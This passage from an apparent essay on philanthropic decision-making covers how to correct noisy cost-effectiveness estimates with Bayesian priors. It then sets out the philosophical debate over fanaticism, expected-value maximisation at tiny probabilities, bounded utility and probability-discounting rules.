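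In the middle row, where the spread is 1.0, the project's median value is 71 and its mean is 270, so it will probably prove worth less than the sure 100 even though its expected value is higher. A donor who turns it down because of the median is not maximising expected value. Amodei's mathematics also confused the median with the mean. Guy Srinivasan, a reader, pointed out that a log-normal error whose logarithm averages zero cannot itself average one. For example, an analyst who is equally likely to be ten times too high or ten times too low overestimates on average. Srinivasan redid the calculation with errors that do average one and found that very uncertain estimates still seldom led to large posterior values.

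More evidence can make up for a narrow class. At a spread of 0.5, four independent analysts who all arrived at 500 would bring the donor's posterior mean to about 98, and a fifth who agreed would bring it above 100.

Gregory Lewis, writing on the EA Forum, expresses such corrections through the correlation between estimated and true values. If both are normally distributed, an estimate z standard deviations above average implies a true value about r × z standard deviations above average, where r is the correlation. The donor's first case corresponds to a correlation of 0.45. The analyst's 500 is 1.52 standard deviations above the average estimate, so the project is probably about 0.68 standard deviations above the average project, which is again 22 units. Someone with data on past forecasts can apply this version without estimating the error separately. However, it assumes that extreme estimates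 are as closely related to true values as ordinary ones are, and extreme estimates often come from broken models.

### Expected value as a goal and as a method

The philosopher Toby Ord, a founder of the charitable giving group Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should shrink their estimates. In a comment on GiveWell's post, he gave the example that somebody who scores 150 on one IQ test will probably score lower on the next, and said his group already made such adjustments informally. But he thought Karnofsky had failed to distinguish choosing the option with the highest expected value from working out what the expected values are. Karnofsky's argument counts against using raw estimates, but correcting them is part of maximising expected value properly.

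Karnofsky doubted that Ord's group followed this in practice. In 2010 one of its members, Will Crouch, had argued that a deworming charity was worth recommending even if it wasted the 26% of its budget that went to other work. The cost of saving a year of healthy life would rise only from $3.40 to $4.60. That reasoning makes sense if $3.40 is accurate, but if it might be wrong by a factor of ten, the 26% hardly matters and the estimate needs checking first.

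Amodei offered a third reading in his own comment. He wrote that expected value may be the correct goal, but that explicit calculations are usually a misleading way to pursue it because they are too hard to do well. He compared them to explaining the Second World War by simulating every elementary particle on Earth. He had meant his formula to show that rough estimates mislead, and he thought using it to make an actual adjustment would be much harder. Karnofsky agreed that expected-value calculations could inform a decision as long as nobody took the numbers literally.

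Ord is right about the rule, since the formula would tell the donor to take a long shot if the class were wide enough. Karnofsky and Amodei's claim is about human competence, and it needs evidence that people do better by weighing considerations informally than by calculating. One commenter cited the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who found in 1979 that crude formulas that add up a few scores often predict better than experts' overall judgement. Karnofsky correctly answered that such formulas are very different from an expected-value calculation full of guesses. But Dawes's result is also evidence against relying on an expert's intuition. It suggests scoring each option on a few fixed criteria, which is close to what GiveWell was doing with its ratings.

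Another commenter, Jonah S., pointed out that the best charities may be many orders of magnitude better than ordinary ones and that intuition is often insensitive to such differences. A donor who relies on a feeling that two projects are both "promising" could miss a thousandfold difference between them. This objection is strongest where true values vary widely, which is also where the formula gives a rough estimate the most weight.

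### Limiting the weight of any one argument

Three years later Karnofsky described his own method in GiveWell's *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). A sequence thinker makes a best guess at each step of one model and accepts whatever follows. A cluster thinker looks at the decision from several perspectives, such as an explicit calculation, expert opinion and the record of similar organisations, and limits how much weight each one gets according to how robust it is. Karnofsky calls a perspective robust, roughly, if its conclusion would survive more information and thought.

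He illustrates the difference with a charity that vaccinates children and another that funds research toward colonising space. The sequence thinker halves the vaccine estimate twice. She cuts the space estimate by 95% for its speculative inputs, by 75% for doubts about the organisation, by 80% because experts favour the vaccines and by another 95% for the weaker record of such charities. This leaves a quarter of the vaccine estimate and 1/8,000 of the space estimate. The space charity still wins if its raw estimate is more than 2,000 times higher, and a guess about trillions of future lives can easily make it so. For the cluster thinker, the same calculation is one weak point in the space charity's favour, and the stronger points favour the vaccines.

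Karnofsky claims that an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another deserves no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times better. The shrinkage formula doesn't support this if the error stays the same, because the posterior mean then rises steadily with the estimate. It does support something similar if more extreme estimates tend to have larger errors. Karnofsky expects them to because long chains of reasoning usually contain mistakes and missing steps, and correcting these more often moves a surprising conclusion toward normal than away from it. He compares the reasoner to a man who knows he is drunk and has thought of an excellent argument for jumping from a height. The man should not trust his own estimate of how much to discount the argument, and a fixed limit on its weight means he doesn't need one.

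Karnofsky (2014), in *Modeling Extreme Model Uncertainty*, tries to derive this behaviour from Bayesian reasoning. He compares a coin toss that pays $100 on heads with an investment that pays $100 if a little-known business goes public. His best guess is that the business has a 60% chance of going public, which he lowers to 50% to be conservative. Each has an expected value of $50 on its own model. If only a third of his past investments have made money, that record should substantially lower his estimate for the investment but hardly change his estimate for the coin, whose odds he understands. He treats the calculation and the track record as two models and combines them with inverse-variance weights, so a model with a large enough error has a negligible effect whatever it implies.

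He acknowledges that the derivation has limits. The simple formula assumes that the models' errors are uncorrelated, and his detailed example uses medians because its heavy-tailed distributions gave implausibly high means. He thinks the same qualitative points hold for means, but this needs checking because in the donor's middle case the median favours one choice and the mean the other.

Cluster thinking also has a drawback, which Karnofsky illustrates from his own experience. He at first resisted the claim that aid does more good in poor countries than in rich ones, as well as some arguments about global catastrophic risks, because they looked like naive chains of logic. He later decided that people had researched them much more thoroughly than he had realised. Someone who limits the weight of an argument without examining it will discount a carefully researched large estimate as much as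 a careless one. Karnofsky therefore recommends sequence thinking for generating and testing ideas, and even thinks the world needs more of it. He reserves cluster thinking mostly for the final choice.

### Can anyone defend a prior?

In the 2019 Coverage Critic essay *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions*, a former analyst who had been the main person responsible for GiveWell's cost-effectiveness models argues that the Bayesian remedy usually cannot work. The analyst accepts it for organisations with plenty of data on both the predicted and the measured value of past projects, but donors rarely have such data, especially for new causes. The essay therefore describes the remedy as a "wrong-way reduction", David Chapman's term for replacing a hard problem with a simple procedure that requires something nobody has.

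The analyst illustrates the difficulty by estimating the chance that someone will emulate a whole human brain in software within his lifetime. He first thinks of 1 in 10,000, then of 1 in 100, and settles on 1 in 1,000 as a compromise. He could have reached a very different number an hour later, and he doubts that such a number belongs in the same formula as the odds of a coin toss. He also thinks Karnofsky's position is inconsistent. Karnofsky says that his brain forms a prior from a great deal of experience but that he usually cannot write it down. The analyst replies that if Karnofsky really had a prior, he could draw it and do the calculation. In the analyst's view, Karnofsky is describing ordinary critical thinking, and calling it Bayesian makes it sound more rigorous than it is.

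One reply is that a donor who refuses to choose a prior may end up acting on one anyway. Taking the analyst's 500 literally gives the same answer as combining it with a flat prior, under which a project worth a billion units was as likely beforehand as one worth ten, and nobody who has looked at charities believes that. Karnofsky made a similar point against donors who claimed to have no strong prior, arguing that everyone has seen the results of some actions and can expect roughly the same of others. This reply works against people who take estimates literally, but it doesn't refute the former analyst, who also distrusts raw estimates and denies that people must turn all uncertainty into probabilities before they can act.

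A second reply is that a decision may not require an exact prior. The donor needs to know only whether the spread of her class is above or below about 0.74, so if every spread she finds believable is on one side, she can decide without choosing among them. If the believable spreads run from 0.5 to 1.5, the formula can't settle the decision, but she can use it to see what she needs to find out. David Barry, another of GiveWell's readers, defended formal models for this reason. He tried to reconstruct the 2011 dispute by assuming that a published estimate of $100 per life saved described the best 5% of charities working on a parasitic disease. If the middle 95% of those charities differed by a factor of ten, the typical one saved a life for about $260. If they differed by a factor of 10,000, it needed about $4,500. Barry concluded that the two groups mostly disagreed about the spread. A wider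 spread made the typical charity look less cost-effective because he had fixed the estimate near the top of the range. He later noticed that he had forgotten to shrink the estimate itself.

One attempt at a general prior, the essay *on priors*, starts from the observation that many interventions achieve little per dollar and a few achieve a great deal. It concludes that the two most reasonable shapes are the log-normal and the Pareto, a power-law distribution. They can differ greatly in how much probability they give to extreme successes. This difference matters most for the mugger's offer. For a claim of 500 units against a class centred on 10, the spread matters more than the choice of shape, unless the analyst's error is very large.

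GiveWell's later practice shows that the correction can be applied twice. GiveWell's *How We Plan to Approach Uncertainty in Our Cost-Effectiveness Models* responds to a proposal to put a probability distribution on every input and rank programmes by a cautious figure, such as the 20th percentile of their cost-effectiveness. GiveWell objected that it had already adjusted most of its inputs to reflect its scepticism, so a further penalty would move the result away from what it believed. It preferred to keep adjusting the inputs. Its second choice was to remove those adjustments and shrink the final estimate toward a prior for that type of programme, which it would still prefer to ranking by a fixed percentile.

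Ranking by the 20th percentile would also change the rule. At a class spread of 1.5, the 20th percentile of the donor's posterior is about 30 units, so she would decline the project even though its posterior mean of 940 units already allows for the analyst's error.

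## The case for following expected value even at tiny probabilities

Suppose the donor has corrected her analyst's estimate and still thinks the project has a 1% chance of producing 50,000 units of good, an expected value of 500 units. If she prefers the sure 100 units, she is rejecting the rule of maximising expected value. She might instead accept the rule at 1% but reject it when the same expected value comes from a one-in-a-billion chance of 500 billion units.

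People who follow the rule at any odds accept fanaticism. Wilkinson, in *In defence of fanaticism*, defines it as the claim that for any probability ε above zero and any finite value v, there is a finite value V such that

a chance ε of V, and otherwise nothing, is better than v for certain.

This definition requires only that, for any given odds, some payoff be large enough to justify the gamble, so a fanatic can still turn down a long shot whose payoff is too small. A fanatic also need not maximise expected value. A donor who cares about the square root of the good she does is risk-averse but still a fanatic. She would give up the sure 100 units for a one-in-a-million chance of more than 10¹⁴ units, whereas an expected-value maximiser would accept the same chance of anything above 100 million. Avoiding fanaticism takes something stronger than ordinary risk aversion, such as capping utility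 or ignoring tiny probabilities.

In Wilkinson's example, $2,000 can either save one person from malaria for certain or fund research into running minds on positronium, an exotic form of matter. The research has perhaps a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of leading to infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson's intuition is to save the one person, but he doesn't trust it. He cites studies in which jurors convicted as readily on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in a million, and in which people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These studies show that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable, but they don't show that the intuition about 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ is wrong, so defenders of following expected value in such cases also need a positive argument.

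### Many bets and one bet

The most familiar argument for maximising expected value is that it pays in the long run. By the law of large numbers, the average result of many independent bets almost certainly ends up close to their expected value. If many donors faced the same choice as this one, each with a separate project, their long shots would probably do more good in total than the sure option:

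| Number of independent grants | Chance that the long shots do more good in total |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 10% |
| 100 | 63% |
| 300 | 95% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% |

Large funders can use this argument. Karnofsky, who had warned donors against taking rough estimates literally, defended "hits-based giving" in 2016. He wrote that Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker he co-founded, would support work with a more than 90% chance of failing if its expected value was high enough. He compared this to venture capital, where a few investments earn most of the returns. An investor who backed only probable successes would risk missing those few. The investor Paul Graham wrote in 2012 that two companies, Dropbox and Airbnb, made up about three-quarters of the value of all the start-ups his firm Y Combinator had funded.

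The number of bets has to be large relative to the odds against each one. If 300 grants each have a 1 in 100 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 95%. If each grant instead had a one-in-a-million chance of producing 500 million units, it would take about 3 million grants to reach the same 95%. The bets also have to be independent. If all 300 projects depend on the same scientific theory, and that theory has a 1% chance of being true, the chance of any success is still 1%.

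Bradley Monton objects that people live once and make too few decisions for such averages to matter. Wilkinson grants that this has force when someone is choosing for her own benefit, but replies that moral decisions concern how the world goes, which depends on a great many people's choices. If all of them maximise expected value, he argues, their long shots will eventually succeed. This is a fair defence of a donor who is one of thousands with unrelated projects. It can't support fanaticism in general, though, because for any finite number of decision-makers there is a probability so small that the whole group should expect no success. Wilkinson thinks the world may well contain infinitely many decision-makers, but relying on that makes the argument depend on cosmology.

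### Double or nothing

Repeating a gamble can also increase the risk of losing everything. In a 2022 interview, the economist Tyler Cowen offered Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, a hypothetical bet with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Bankman-Fried said he would take it, provided the two Earths didn't interact. When Cowen objected that playing repeatedly would end in nothing, Bankman-Fried answered that it might lead to an enormously valuable existence.

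Each round multiplies the expected value by 2 × 0.51 = 1.02 and the chance of survival by 0.51:

| Rounds played | Chance that anything survives | Expected value, in Earths |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 5 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1 in 840 | 1.22 |
| 20 | 1 in 700,000 | 1.49 |
| 35 | 1 in 17 billion | 2.00 |

The law of large numbers applies to sums of separate results, and a failed grant costs a funder only that grant. Here the results multiply, so one loss wipes out every earlier win and ends the game. A gambler who staked just 2% of his money on each round at the same odds would typically have about seven times his starting money after 10,000 rounds. But someone who maximises expected money would stake everything, because that raises his expected total by 2% per round, while staking 2% raises it by only 0.04%. He also has no best time to stop, because playing another round always raises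 his expected total, yet if he never stops, he will lose everything with probability 1.

### The devil's deals

Someone can refuse Cowen's bet without having a view on tiny probabilities, since a single round is already close to an even chance of losing everything. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, describe a chain of bets in which each step adds almost no risk. A woman on her deathbed has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years with probability 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Deal n gives 10ⁿ years with probability 0.999ⁿ:

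| Deal | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.905 |
| 693 | 10⁶⁹³ | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | less than 1 in 10²¹ |

Each swap makes the payoff ten times larger and cuts its probability by only a thousandth, so refusing one seems absurdly cautious. But a woman who accepts all 50,000 gives up a guaranteed year of life and will almost certainly die that night.

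For any sure good and any tiny probability p, a finite number of slight cuts in probability leads from certainty down to p. If a large enough increase in the payoff can make up for each cut, every prospect in the chain can be better than the one before. If betterness is also transitive, the last prospect, a probability p of a much larger payoff, is better than the sure good. Beckstead and Thomas call this result recklessness, which is nearly the same as fanaticism.

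One way to avoid it is to accept what Beckstead and Thomas call timidity, the view that even an arbitrarily small drop in probability sometimes outweighs any finite increase in the payoff. The other is to deny transitivity. The woman could then prefer each new ticket to the last and still prefer her original year to the final ticket, but she would want to swap back and would end up where she started. Beckstead and Thomas mostly set this option aside, though they think it fair for someone to become more confident in it after seeing the problems with the other two.

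Wilkinson uses a similar chain, which he credits to Beckstead. Its first step goes from saving one life for certain to saving 10¹⁰ lives with probability 0.999999. Besides transitivity, the argument relies on a premise he calls Minimal Tradeoffs, which says that there is some proportional cut in probability that a large enough payoff can always offset. He concedes that a critic could reject this premise and give up little more than an intuition.

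Beckstead and Thomas make the case for following expected value harder to deny. Imagine a raffle with a 10% chance of setting off a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid donor might think this at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of people, however large. Now an engineer changes the machine so that it saves 10,000 people, except that one time in a hundred it malfunctions and saves 999. The next version saves 100,000, or 998 if it malfunctions. Each change saves one fewer person in the rare case and ten times as many in a case 99 times as likely. After 1,000 changes, the machine saves 10¹⁰⁰³ people, or nobody if it malfunctions. The donor now has a 9.9% chance of saving a vast number of people. To maintain that this is no better than the original raffle, she must deny that every change made the gamble better.

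Still, the intuition that each step is an improvement also involves numbers nobody can picture. If people can't be trusted to judge a tiny chance of 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years, they may be no better at judging how much 10⁴⁰⁰⁰¹ years improves on 10⁴⁰⁰⁰⁰.

Wilkinson's second argument assumes that multiplying every payoff by the same factor shouldn't change which option is better. Suppose no payoff at probability ε beats some sure value v. Scaling down, no payoff at ε beats any sure good, however trivial. There must then be two probabilities between ε and certainty, as close together as one likes, such that even an astronomical payoff at the lower one is no better than a trivial payoff at the higher one. According to *Summary*, a forum post condensing the paper, opponents of fanaticism must either accept this sensitivity to tiny differences in probability or let the ranking of options depend on the scale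 of the payoffs. Someone who believes that value has a ceiling will let scale matter, because doubling a payoff near the ceiling adds very little value.

### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

A stranger problem with a ceiling is that the donor's choice can depend on what has happened elsewhere, because that affects how close the world is to the ceiling. Suppose her utility is x ÷ (x + 1,000), where x is the total number of units of good in the world, so it can never exceed 1. If the rest of the world contains nothing of value, the sure 100 units are worth 0.091 to her and the 1% chance of 50,000 is worth 0.0098. If ancient Egypt contained 100,000 units, both options are worth far less because the world is already close to the ceiling, but the long shot is now worth more than three times as much as the sure thing. She would therefore have to research ancient Egypt before making a grant that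 can't affect anyone who lived there. Wilkinson calls this the Egyptology objection, after a similar argument in population ethics. Her ranking violates Background Independence, the principle that adding the same fixed outcome to both options never changes which is better.

Beckstead and Thomas give a version of the argument that applies to every timid view. Timidity implies that n lives with probability p + q can be no worse than n + N lives with probability p, even if q is less than a trillionth of p and N is a trillion times n. Suppose that n of those lives will exist in a distant galaxy with probability p whatever anyone here does. People here are then choosing between n lives with probability q and N lives with probability p. The second option offers a trillion times as many lives with over a trillion times the probability, but the timid view still doesn't rank it higher.

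Wilkinson's Indology objection is aimed at views that reject fanaticism but satisfy Background Independence. He chose the ancient Indus Valley because archaeologists know less about it than about Egypt. Anyone who rejects fanaticism must sometimes think that a long shot is no better than a sure thing. The objection starts with a donor who thinks this of, say, the 1% chance of 50,000 units and the sure 100.

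Wilkinson next adds the donor's uncertainty about the past. Suppose the value of life in the Indus Valley follows a Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, and has a 50% chance of being within 10,000 units of zero. The total value of the world then has a 50.32% chance of exceeding zero with the sure thing and a 50.44% chance with the long shot. The chances of exceeding 100,000 are 3.18% and 3.20%. The long shot also has the higher chance of exceeding every other total. This means that it stochastically dominates the sure thing, and nearly all decision theorists agree that a dominating option is better, so the donor must now choose the long shot.

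Finally, suppose she could spend years on research and learn exactly how well life in the Indus Valley went. By Background Independence, she would then go back to judging the long shot no better, whatever she had learned. She knows this in advance, yet she must judge the long shot better until she does the research. Wilkinson finds this more absurd than fanaticism.

A critic can doubt that anyone's uncertainty about the distant past has such heavy tails, although Wilkinson's argument requires only that this be possible. She can also reject his assumption that value simply adds up across times and places. *On two arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) describes a view that puts separate ceilings on the value of what is nearby and of what is far away, then adds the two. Ancient Egypt then no longer affects the donor's comparison, and both objections fail. The drawback is that the value of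 a distant galaxy can reach its ceiling, after which no further improvement there could make up for a large loss here.

### The fanatic's own reversals

The Indology objection relies mainly on the premise that if one option would be no better than another whatever we learned, it is no better now. Russell calls this premise Negative Reflection and shows that fanatics who accept stochastic dominance violate it too.

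His proof uses a general form of the St. Petersburg game. A fanatic can always find a payoff x₁ such that a one-half chance of it beats a given sure good, then a payoff x₂ such that a one-quarter chance of it beats x₁ for certain, and so on forever. A gamble that offers all these payoffs at those probabilities is better than each of its possible outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas consider this a serious objection to recklessness, because it conflicts with the principle that an option better than each possible outcome of a gamble is better than the gamble. To keep that principle, a fanatic would have to deny that an option certain to turn out at least as well as another is at least as good, and that denial is even harder to accept.

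Russell and Isaacs (2020), in *Infinite Prospects*, illustrate the trouble using the example of Lin, who values money in proportion to its amount. She has a ticket for a St. Petersburg game and sees an offer to swap it for a ticket to a separate game plus $100. She pays $50 for the ride there and back. When she arrives, she learns that the other ticket has won $16. Her own unplayed ticket is worth more to her than any finite sum, so she refuses the swap and goes home $50 poorer. She would have refused after any other result too, since it would also have been finite, so her plan was certain to leave her worse off than staying home. In a variant, she pays $50 to avoid hearing how her own ticket did, because she knows the news would make her accept a bad trade.

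Lin's preferences cause no trouble in games with finitely many outcomes, so a fanatic might say that no real decision is like the one she faces. Russell disagrees, because there are infinitely many live possibilities for what the universe is like. He makes a similar objection to the distant-galaxy argument, which assumes that something unaffected by a choice never changes which option is better. St. Petersburg games break that rule too. Let W be a St. Petersburg game that creates 2, 4, 8, … happy lives. Let X create one life if an extra coin lands heads, and twice the result of W, minus one, if it lands tails. Let Y do the same with heads and tails reversed. X and Y each have the same odds as a game that creates one life fewer than W, so W is better than either. If the rule held, two copies of W, both with the same result, would therefore be better than X and Y combined. But that is impossible,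 because the two pairs always create the same number of lives.

If a fanatic restricts the rule to prospects with finitely many outcomes, the distant-galaxy argument works again. Russell asks what could justify the restriction, since the original thought about distant galaxies had nothing to do with how many outcomes a gamble has. He doesn't claim to know whether fanaticism is true. In *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, Tarsney (2023) argues that rejecting fanaticism in full generality also conflicts with very plausible principles, including a minimal form of dominance. But he argues that a positive case for even a weak fanaticism needs more contentious premises. A donor can therefore still think that neither choice is required of her.

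Infinite payoffs raise another problem for the fanatic. If a tiny chance of some finite payoff beats a sure good, the same chance of an infinite payoff must also beat it. Beckstead and Thomas imagine descendants who are almost sure that infinite value is impossible and must divide vast resources between building a utopia and searching for a way to create infinite value. If they were fanatics, they would probably devote nearly everything to the search until they were certain that infinite value was impossible. Today the effect on decisions might be small, since protecting civilisation is plausibly the best way to pursue both finite and infinite value. But a fanatic's main reason to prevent climate change would be the chance that someone later finds a source of infinite value.

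A donor who is torn between these views may not be able to stay neutral. Suppose she divides her confidence among several theories of value and maximises expected utility under that uncertainty, as she would under any other. Suppose also that she is indifferent between two options when every theory ranks them equally, and prefers one whenever at least one theory ranks it higher and none ranks it lower. Beckstead and Thomas show that her utility must then be a weighted sum of the theories' utilities, with every weight above zero. If even one theory sets no upper limit on utility, the sum has no upper limit either, and her choices will be fanatical however little she believes that theory. Beckstead and Thomas regard this as a problem for this way of handling moral uncertainty as much as a reason to accept fanaticism. She could instead act on whichever theory she finds most credible, but when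 that theory ranked two options equally, she would be indifferent between them even if every other theory ranked the same one higher.

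## The case for limiting the weight of tiny probabilities

Suppose the donor fully believes that a project has a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 500 billion units of good, but she would still prefer the sure 100. She then needs a rule other than maximising the expected number of units. Philosophers have proposed several, none of which uses a reference class. The donor might use the record of similar projects to decide whether the chance is one in a billion or one in a trillion, but the rules apply only once she has settled on a probability.

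Kosonen (2022), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, uses an imagined case to show why someone might want to limit the weight of tiny probabilities. Satan offers to flip a heavily biased coin. If it lands heads, he will create a thousand googolplex happy planets (a googolplex is 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros). If it lands tails, everyone on Earth suffers excruciating pain for fifty years, and then he repeats the offer. Even if people accept all 20 million offers he can make before the Sun destroys life on Earth, the chance of ever getting heads is one in a googolplex. Expected value favours accepting every time. Kosonen points out that the usual long-run argument for maximising expected value supports refusing here, because refusing is almost certain to be the better policy.

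### A ceiling on utility

The donor could keep maximising expected utility but put a ceiling on utility, as in the example about ancient Egypt. The general form of the formula used there is

utility = x ÷ (x + k)

where x is the total number of units of good in the world and k is the total at which utility reaches half of its ceiling of 1. With k = 1,000, further gains soon stop mattering much:

| Total units | Utility | Gain in utility from doubling the total |
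|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.091 | 0.076 |
| 1,000 | 0.500 | 0.167 |
| 100,000 | 0.990 | 0.005 |
| 1 billion | 0.999999 | 0.0000005 |

Her utility is capped at one unit, so starting from an empty world, a one-in-a-billion chance of any prize, however large, adds at most a billionth of a unit to her expected utility. The sure 100 adds more than that, so she takes it. She can still believe that the billionth life saved matters as much as the first, because the cap limits only how much risk she will take to save more lives.

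Barrett (2024), in *In Defence of Moderation*, objects that a ceiling can also make people refuse gambles that are very likely to succeed. In his example, a donation can either save a thousand lives for certain or fund research with a 90% chance of producing 10²⁷ happy lives. If k is 100 lives and the world is otherwise empty, saving the thousand has a utility of 0.909 and the research at most 0.9, so the donor turns down the research. Raising k to 1,000 makes her choose the research. But if she raises it to a trillion to be safe, she'll accept the one-in-a-billion gamble again. A ceiling limits the value of large payoffs at every probability, so she can't use it to reduce the weight of tiny probabilities alone.

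Barrett also describes someone who is almost sure that the world contains 10 billion lives but thinks there is a 10⁻¹⁸ chance that she is alone. If her utility levels off quickly enough, she would rather add one life in the case where she is alone than 10⁶⁰ lives in the case where she isn't. Barrett considers this worse than fanaticism, because the person is choosing a tiny chance of a tiny gain.

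Kosonen shows that a ceiling can also lead to choices that are, in expectation, better for no one and worse for some. Suppose the donor can either give a thousand people 4.9 units each for certain or toss a single coin to decide whether they all get 10 units or nothing. Each person expects 5 units from the toss. With k = 1,000, however, the donor gives the certain option a utility of 0.83 and the toss only 0.45, so she chooses the certain option even though it is slightly worse for everyone in expectation.

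One reply is that it can be reasonable to care how people's fates are linked. In *Small Probabilities and High Stakes*, Tarsney (2026) imagines that a black hole will destroy all life on Earth in fifty years and that humanity can build only one of two escape ships. Design 1 works only if the universe is vast and almost certainly full of other civilisations. Design 2 works only if the universe is small and humans are probably alone. Scientists think the two possibilities are equally likely, and no individual's prospects depend on the design. Tarsney finds it reasonable to prefer Design 2, because some civilisation will then very probably survive whichever possibility is true. If he is right, the donor may sometimes prefer a less risky total outcome even when no individual gains from it.

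Kosonen also notes that the standard axioms of expected utility theory imply a bounded utility function. A commenter on the EA Forum post *Why I'm a fanatic* adds that the arguments for some of those axioms apply equally to gambles with finitely and infinitely many outcomes, so a fanatic who makes an exception for the infinite ones weakens her own argument.

### Ignoring probabilities below a threshold

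Under small-probability discounting, in the version that Nicholas Smith defended in 2014, one ignores any outcome whose probability is below a threshold. Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude the donor's one-in-a-billion gamble, and so would the 1 in 144,768 that Condorcet proposed in 1785. Bradley Monton's threshold, which Barrett gives as 1 in two quadrillion, is much lower. Someone who used it would still accept the gamble, but would value the St. Petersburg game at only about $50, because the prizes after the first fifty flips are too unlikely to count.

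However, a donor who uses a threshold may value the same prospect differently depending on how finely its outcomes are described. Suppose a research project has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing about a million units of good. With Buffon's threshold, the donor values it at about 1,000 units. Now suppose that twenty laboratories are equally likely to make the discovery, and that the benefit would differ by a few units depending on which one did. Each of the twenty successful outcomes then has a probability of 1 in 20,000. The donor ignores all of them because each falls below the threshold, and so values the project at nothing.

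A series of small risks causes a similar problem. If crossing a road without looking carries a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, someone with Buffon's threshold ignores the risk every time. Over 10,000 crossings, her chance of being killed is about 9.5%. She could apply the threshold to the whole habit instead, but she must then decide which choices belong together. Kosonen considers a collective version, which looks at the difference that many people's choices make together, and finds problems with it too.

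Tail discounting, one of several forms of discounting that Kosonen compares, solves the problem of the twenty laboratories. The donor orders the outcomes from worst to best and ignores a small slice of probability at each end, rather than judging outcomes one by one. With a threshold of 1 in 10,000, she drops only the best of the twenty successes and values the project at about 950 units. She can use ordinary expected value to break ties, so when two options are otherwise equal, she will still choose the one that adds a one-in-a-billion chance of saving an extra life.

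Tail discounting lets a funder refuse a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of producing 500 billion units of value, but only if such a large total is otherwise very unlikely. Suppose there is already a 1% chance that the world will contain 500 billion units whatever she does, and funding the project raises this to 1.0000001%. Tail discounting doesn't ignore an outcome with a 1% chance, so the increase counts in full and she funds the same project she would otherwise refuse.

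Most real long shots make a tiny change to a probability that is already much larger. As Tarsney points out, a voter's candidate already has a reasonable chance of winning, and her vote raises that chance very slightly rather than turning certain defeat into a tiny chance of victory. The same is true of someone who works to prevent human extinction. A rule that ignores tiny probabilities but gives full weight to tiny changes in larger ones will therefore seldom affect these decisions.

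Barrett prefers difference-making discounting, which avoids this problem. The donor first compares each option's outcome with what would have happened anyway, then ignores the extreme tails of the distribution of possible differences. The project has only a one-in-a-billion chance of making a difference, so the donor declines it whatever the rest of the world is like.

Tarsney describes another solution, quantile discounting, which compares two options percentile by percentile, from the worst outcome to the best. The sure 100 units make the world slightly better at almost every percentile. The long shot makes it much better, but only across a billionth of the range. If only one option is better across a range at least as wide as the threshold, the donor chooses that option.

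Both solutions can produce circular preferences, as a game based on Tarsney's argument shows. A player will roll a fair thousand-sided die, and every face pays 1,000 years of happy life. Someone offers to add a year to every face and then take 1,000 years from face 1. This improves 999 faces and makes one much worse, so a player who ignores chances below 1 in 500 accepts. The next offer adds another year to every face and takes 1,000 from face 2, and so on through all the faces. After a thousand trades, each face has gained 1,000 years and lost 1,000, so the player has the original payoffs again despite preferring each new die to the one before.

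Tarsney shows that any rule that always favours a large enough sure improvement over a small enough shift in probability has this problem. The result assumes that every outcome could be better and that the person prefers the better of two certain outcomes. A lower threshold makes the circle of trades longer, and a threshold of one in a billion would require at least about a billion trades. This makes the person harder to exploit in practice, but their preferences are still inconsistent.

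### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett calls a theory moderate if it rejects fanaticism. He thinks fanaticism is so implausible that only a very strong argument could justify it. He also argues that the main objections to ignoring tiny probabilities either can be answered or are no worse than the problems fanaticism faces.

In the devil's chain of deals, each step cuts the probability slightly and multiplies the reward. The moderate has to stop somewhere, but any exact stopping point seems absurd. Barrett answers that the threshold is vague. A slight reduction never seems to make a probability negligible, yet one in 10²⁷ clearly is, just as removing one hair never seems to make someone bald, yet some people clearly are. This explains why each step looks like an improvement even though the last deal looks terrible, but it doesn't tell the woman on her deathbed when to stop. Barrett also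 concedes that vagueness won't protect someone who uses difference-making discounting and accepts the deals one at a time, because each new ticket becomes the starting point for judging the next.

He also accepts that moderates can pay for nothing. In his example, two boxes have these contents:

| | 5% chance | 5% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | $1,000,000 | $0 | $20 |
| Safe | $1,000 | $1,000 | $10 |

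Suppose someone ignores tails with a probability of up to 5%, a threshold Barrett sets unrealistically high to keep the numbers simple. She ignores the chance of a million dollars in Risky, so she values Risky at $20. She counts the 10% chance of $1,000 in Safe, so she values Safe at $109 and pays a small fee to get it. She then learns whether the boxes are winners (the first two columns) or losers (the last). If they are losers, Risky holds $20 and Safe holds $10. If they are winners, Risky has an even chance of a million dollars, which is now far too likely to ignore. Either way, she pays again to swap Safe for Risky, which she could have had for free at the start.

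Barrett replies that the fanatic does worse. Someone who values a St. Petersburg game above every finite prize will pay any finite amount to swap a known prize for a fresh game, whereas the moderate's losses are limited. However, the fanatic's loss requires a game with infinitely many outcomes, while the moderate's requires only two boxes, which weakens Barrett's reply. Barrett would be satisfied if the two did equally badly, since he starts from the view that fanaticism is very implausible. A reader who doesn't share that view has less reason to side with him. He also acknowledges that bounded utility can avoid both kinds of loss, and he rejects it mainly because of what it implies in particular cases.

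### Giving extra weight to the worst outcomes

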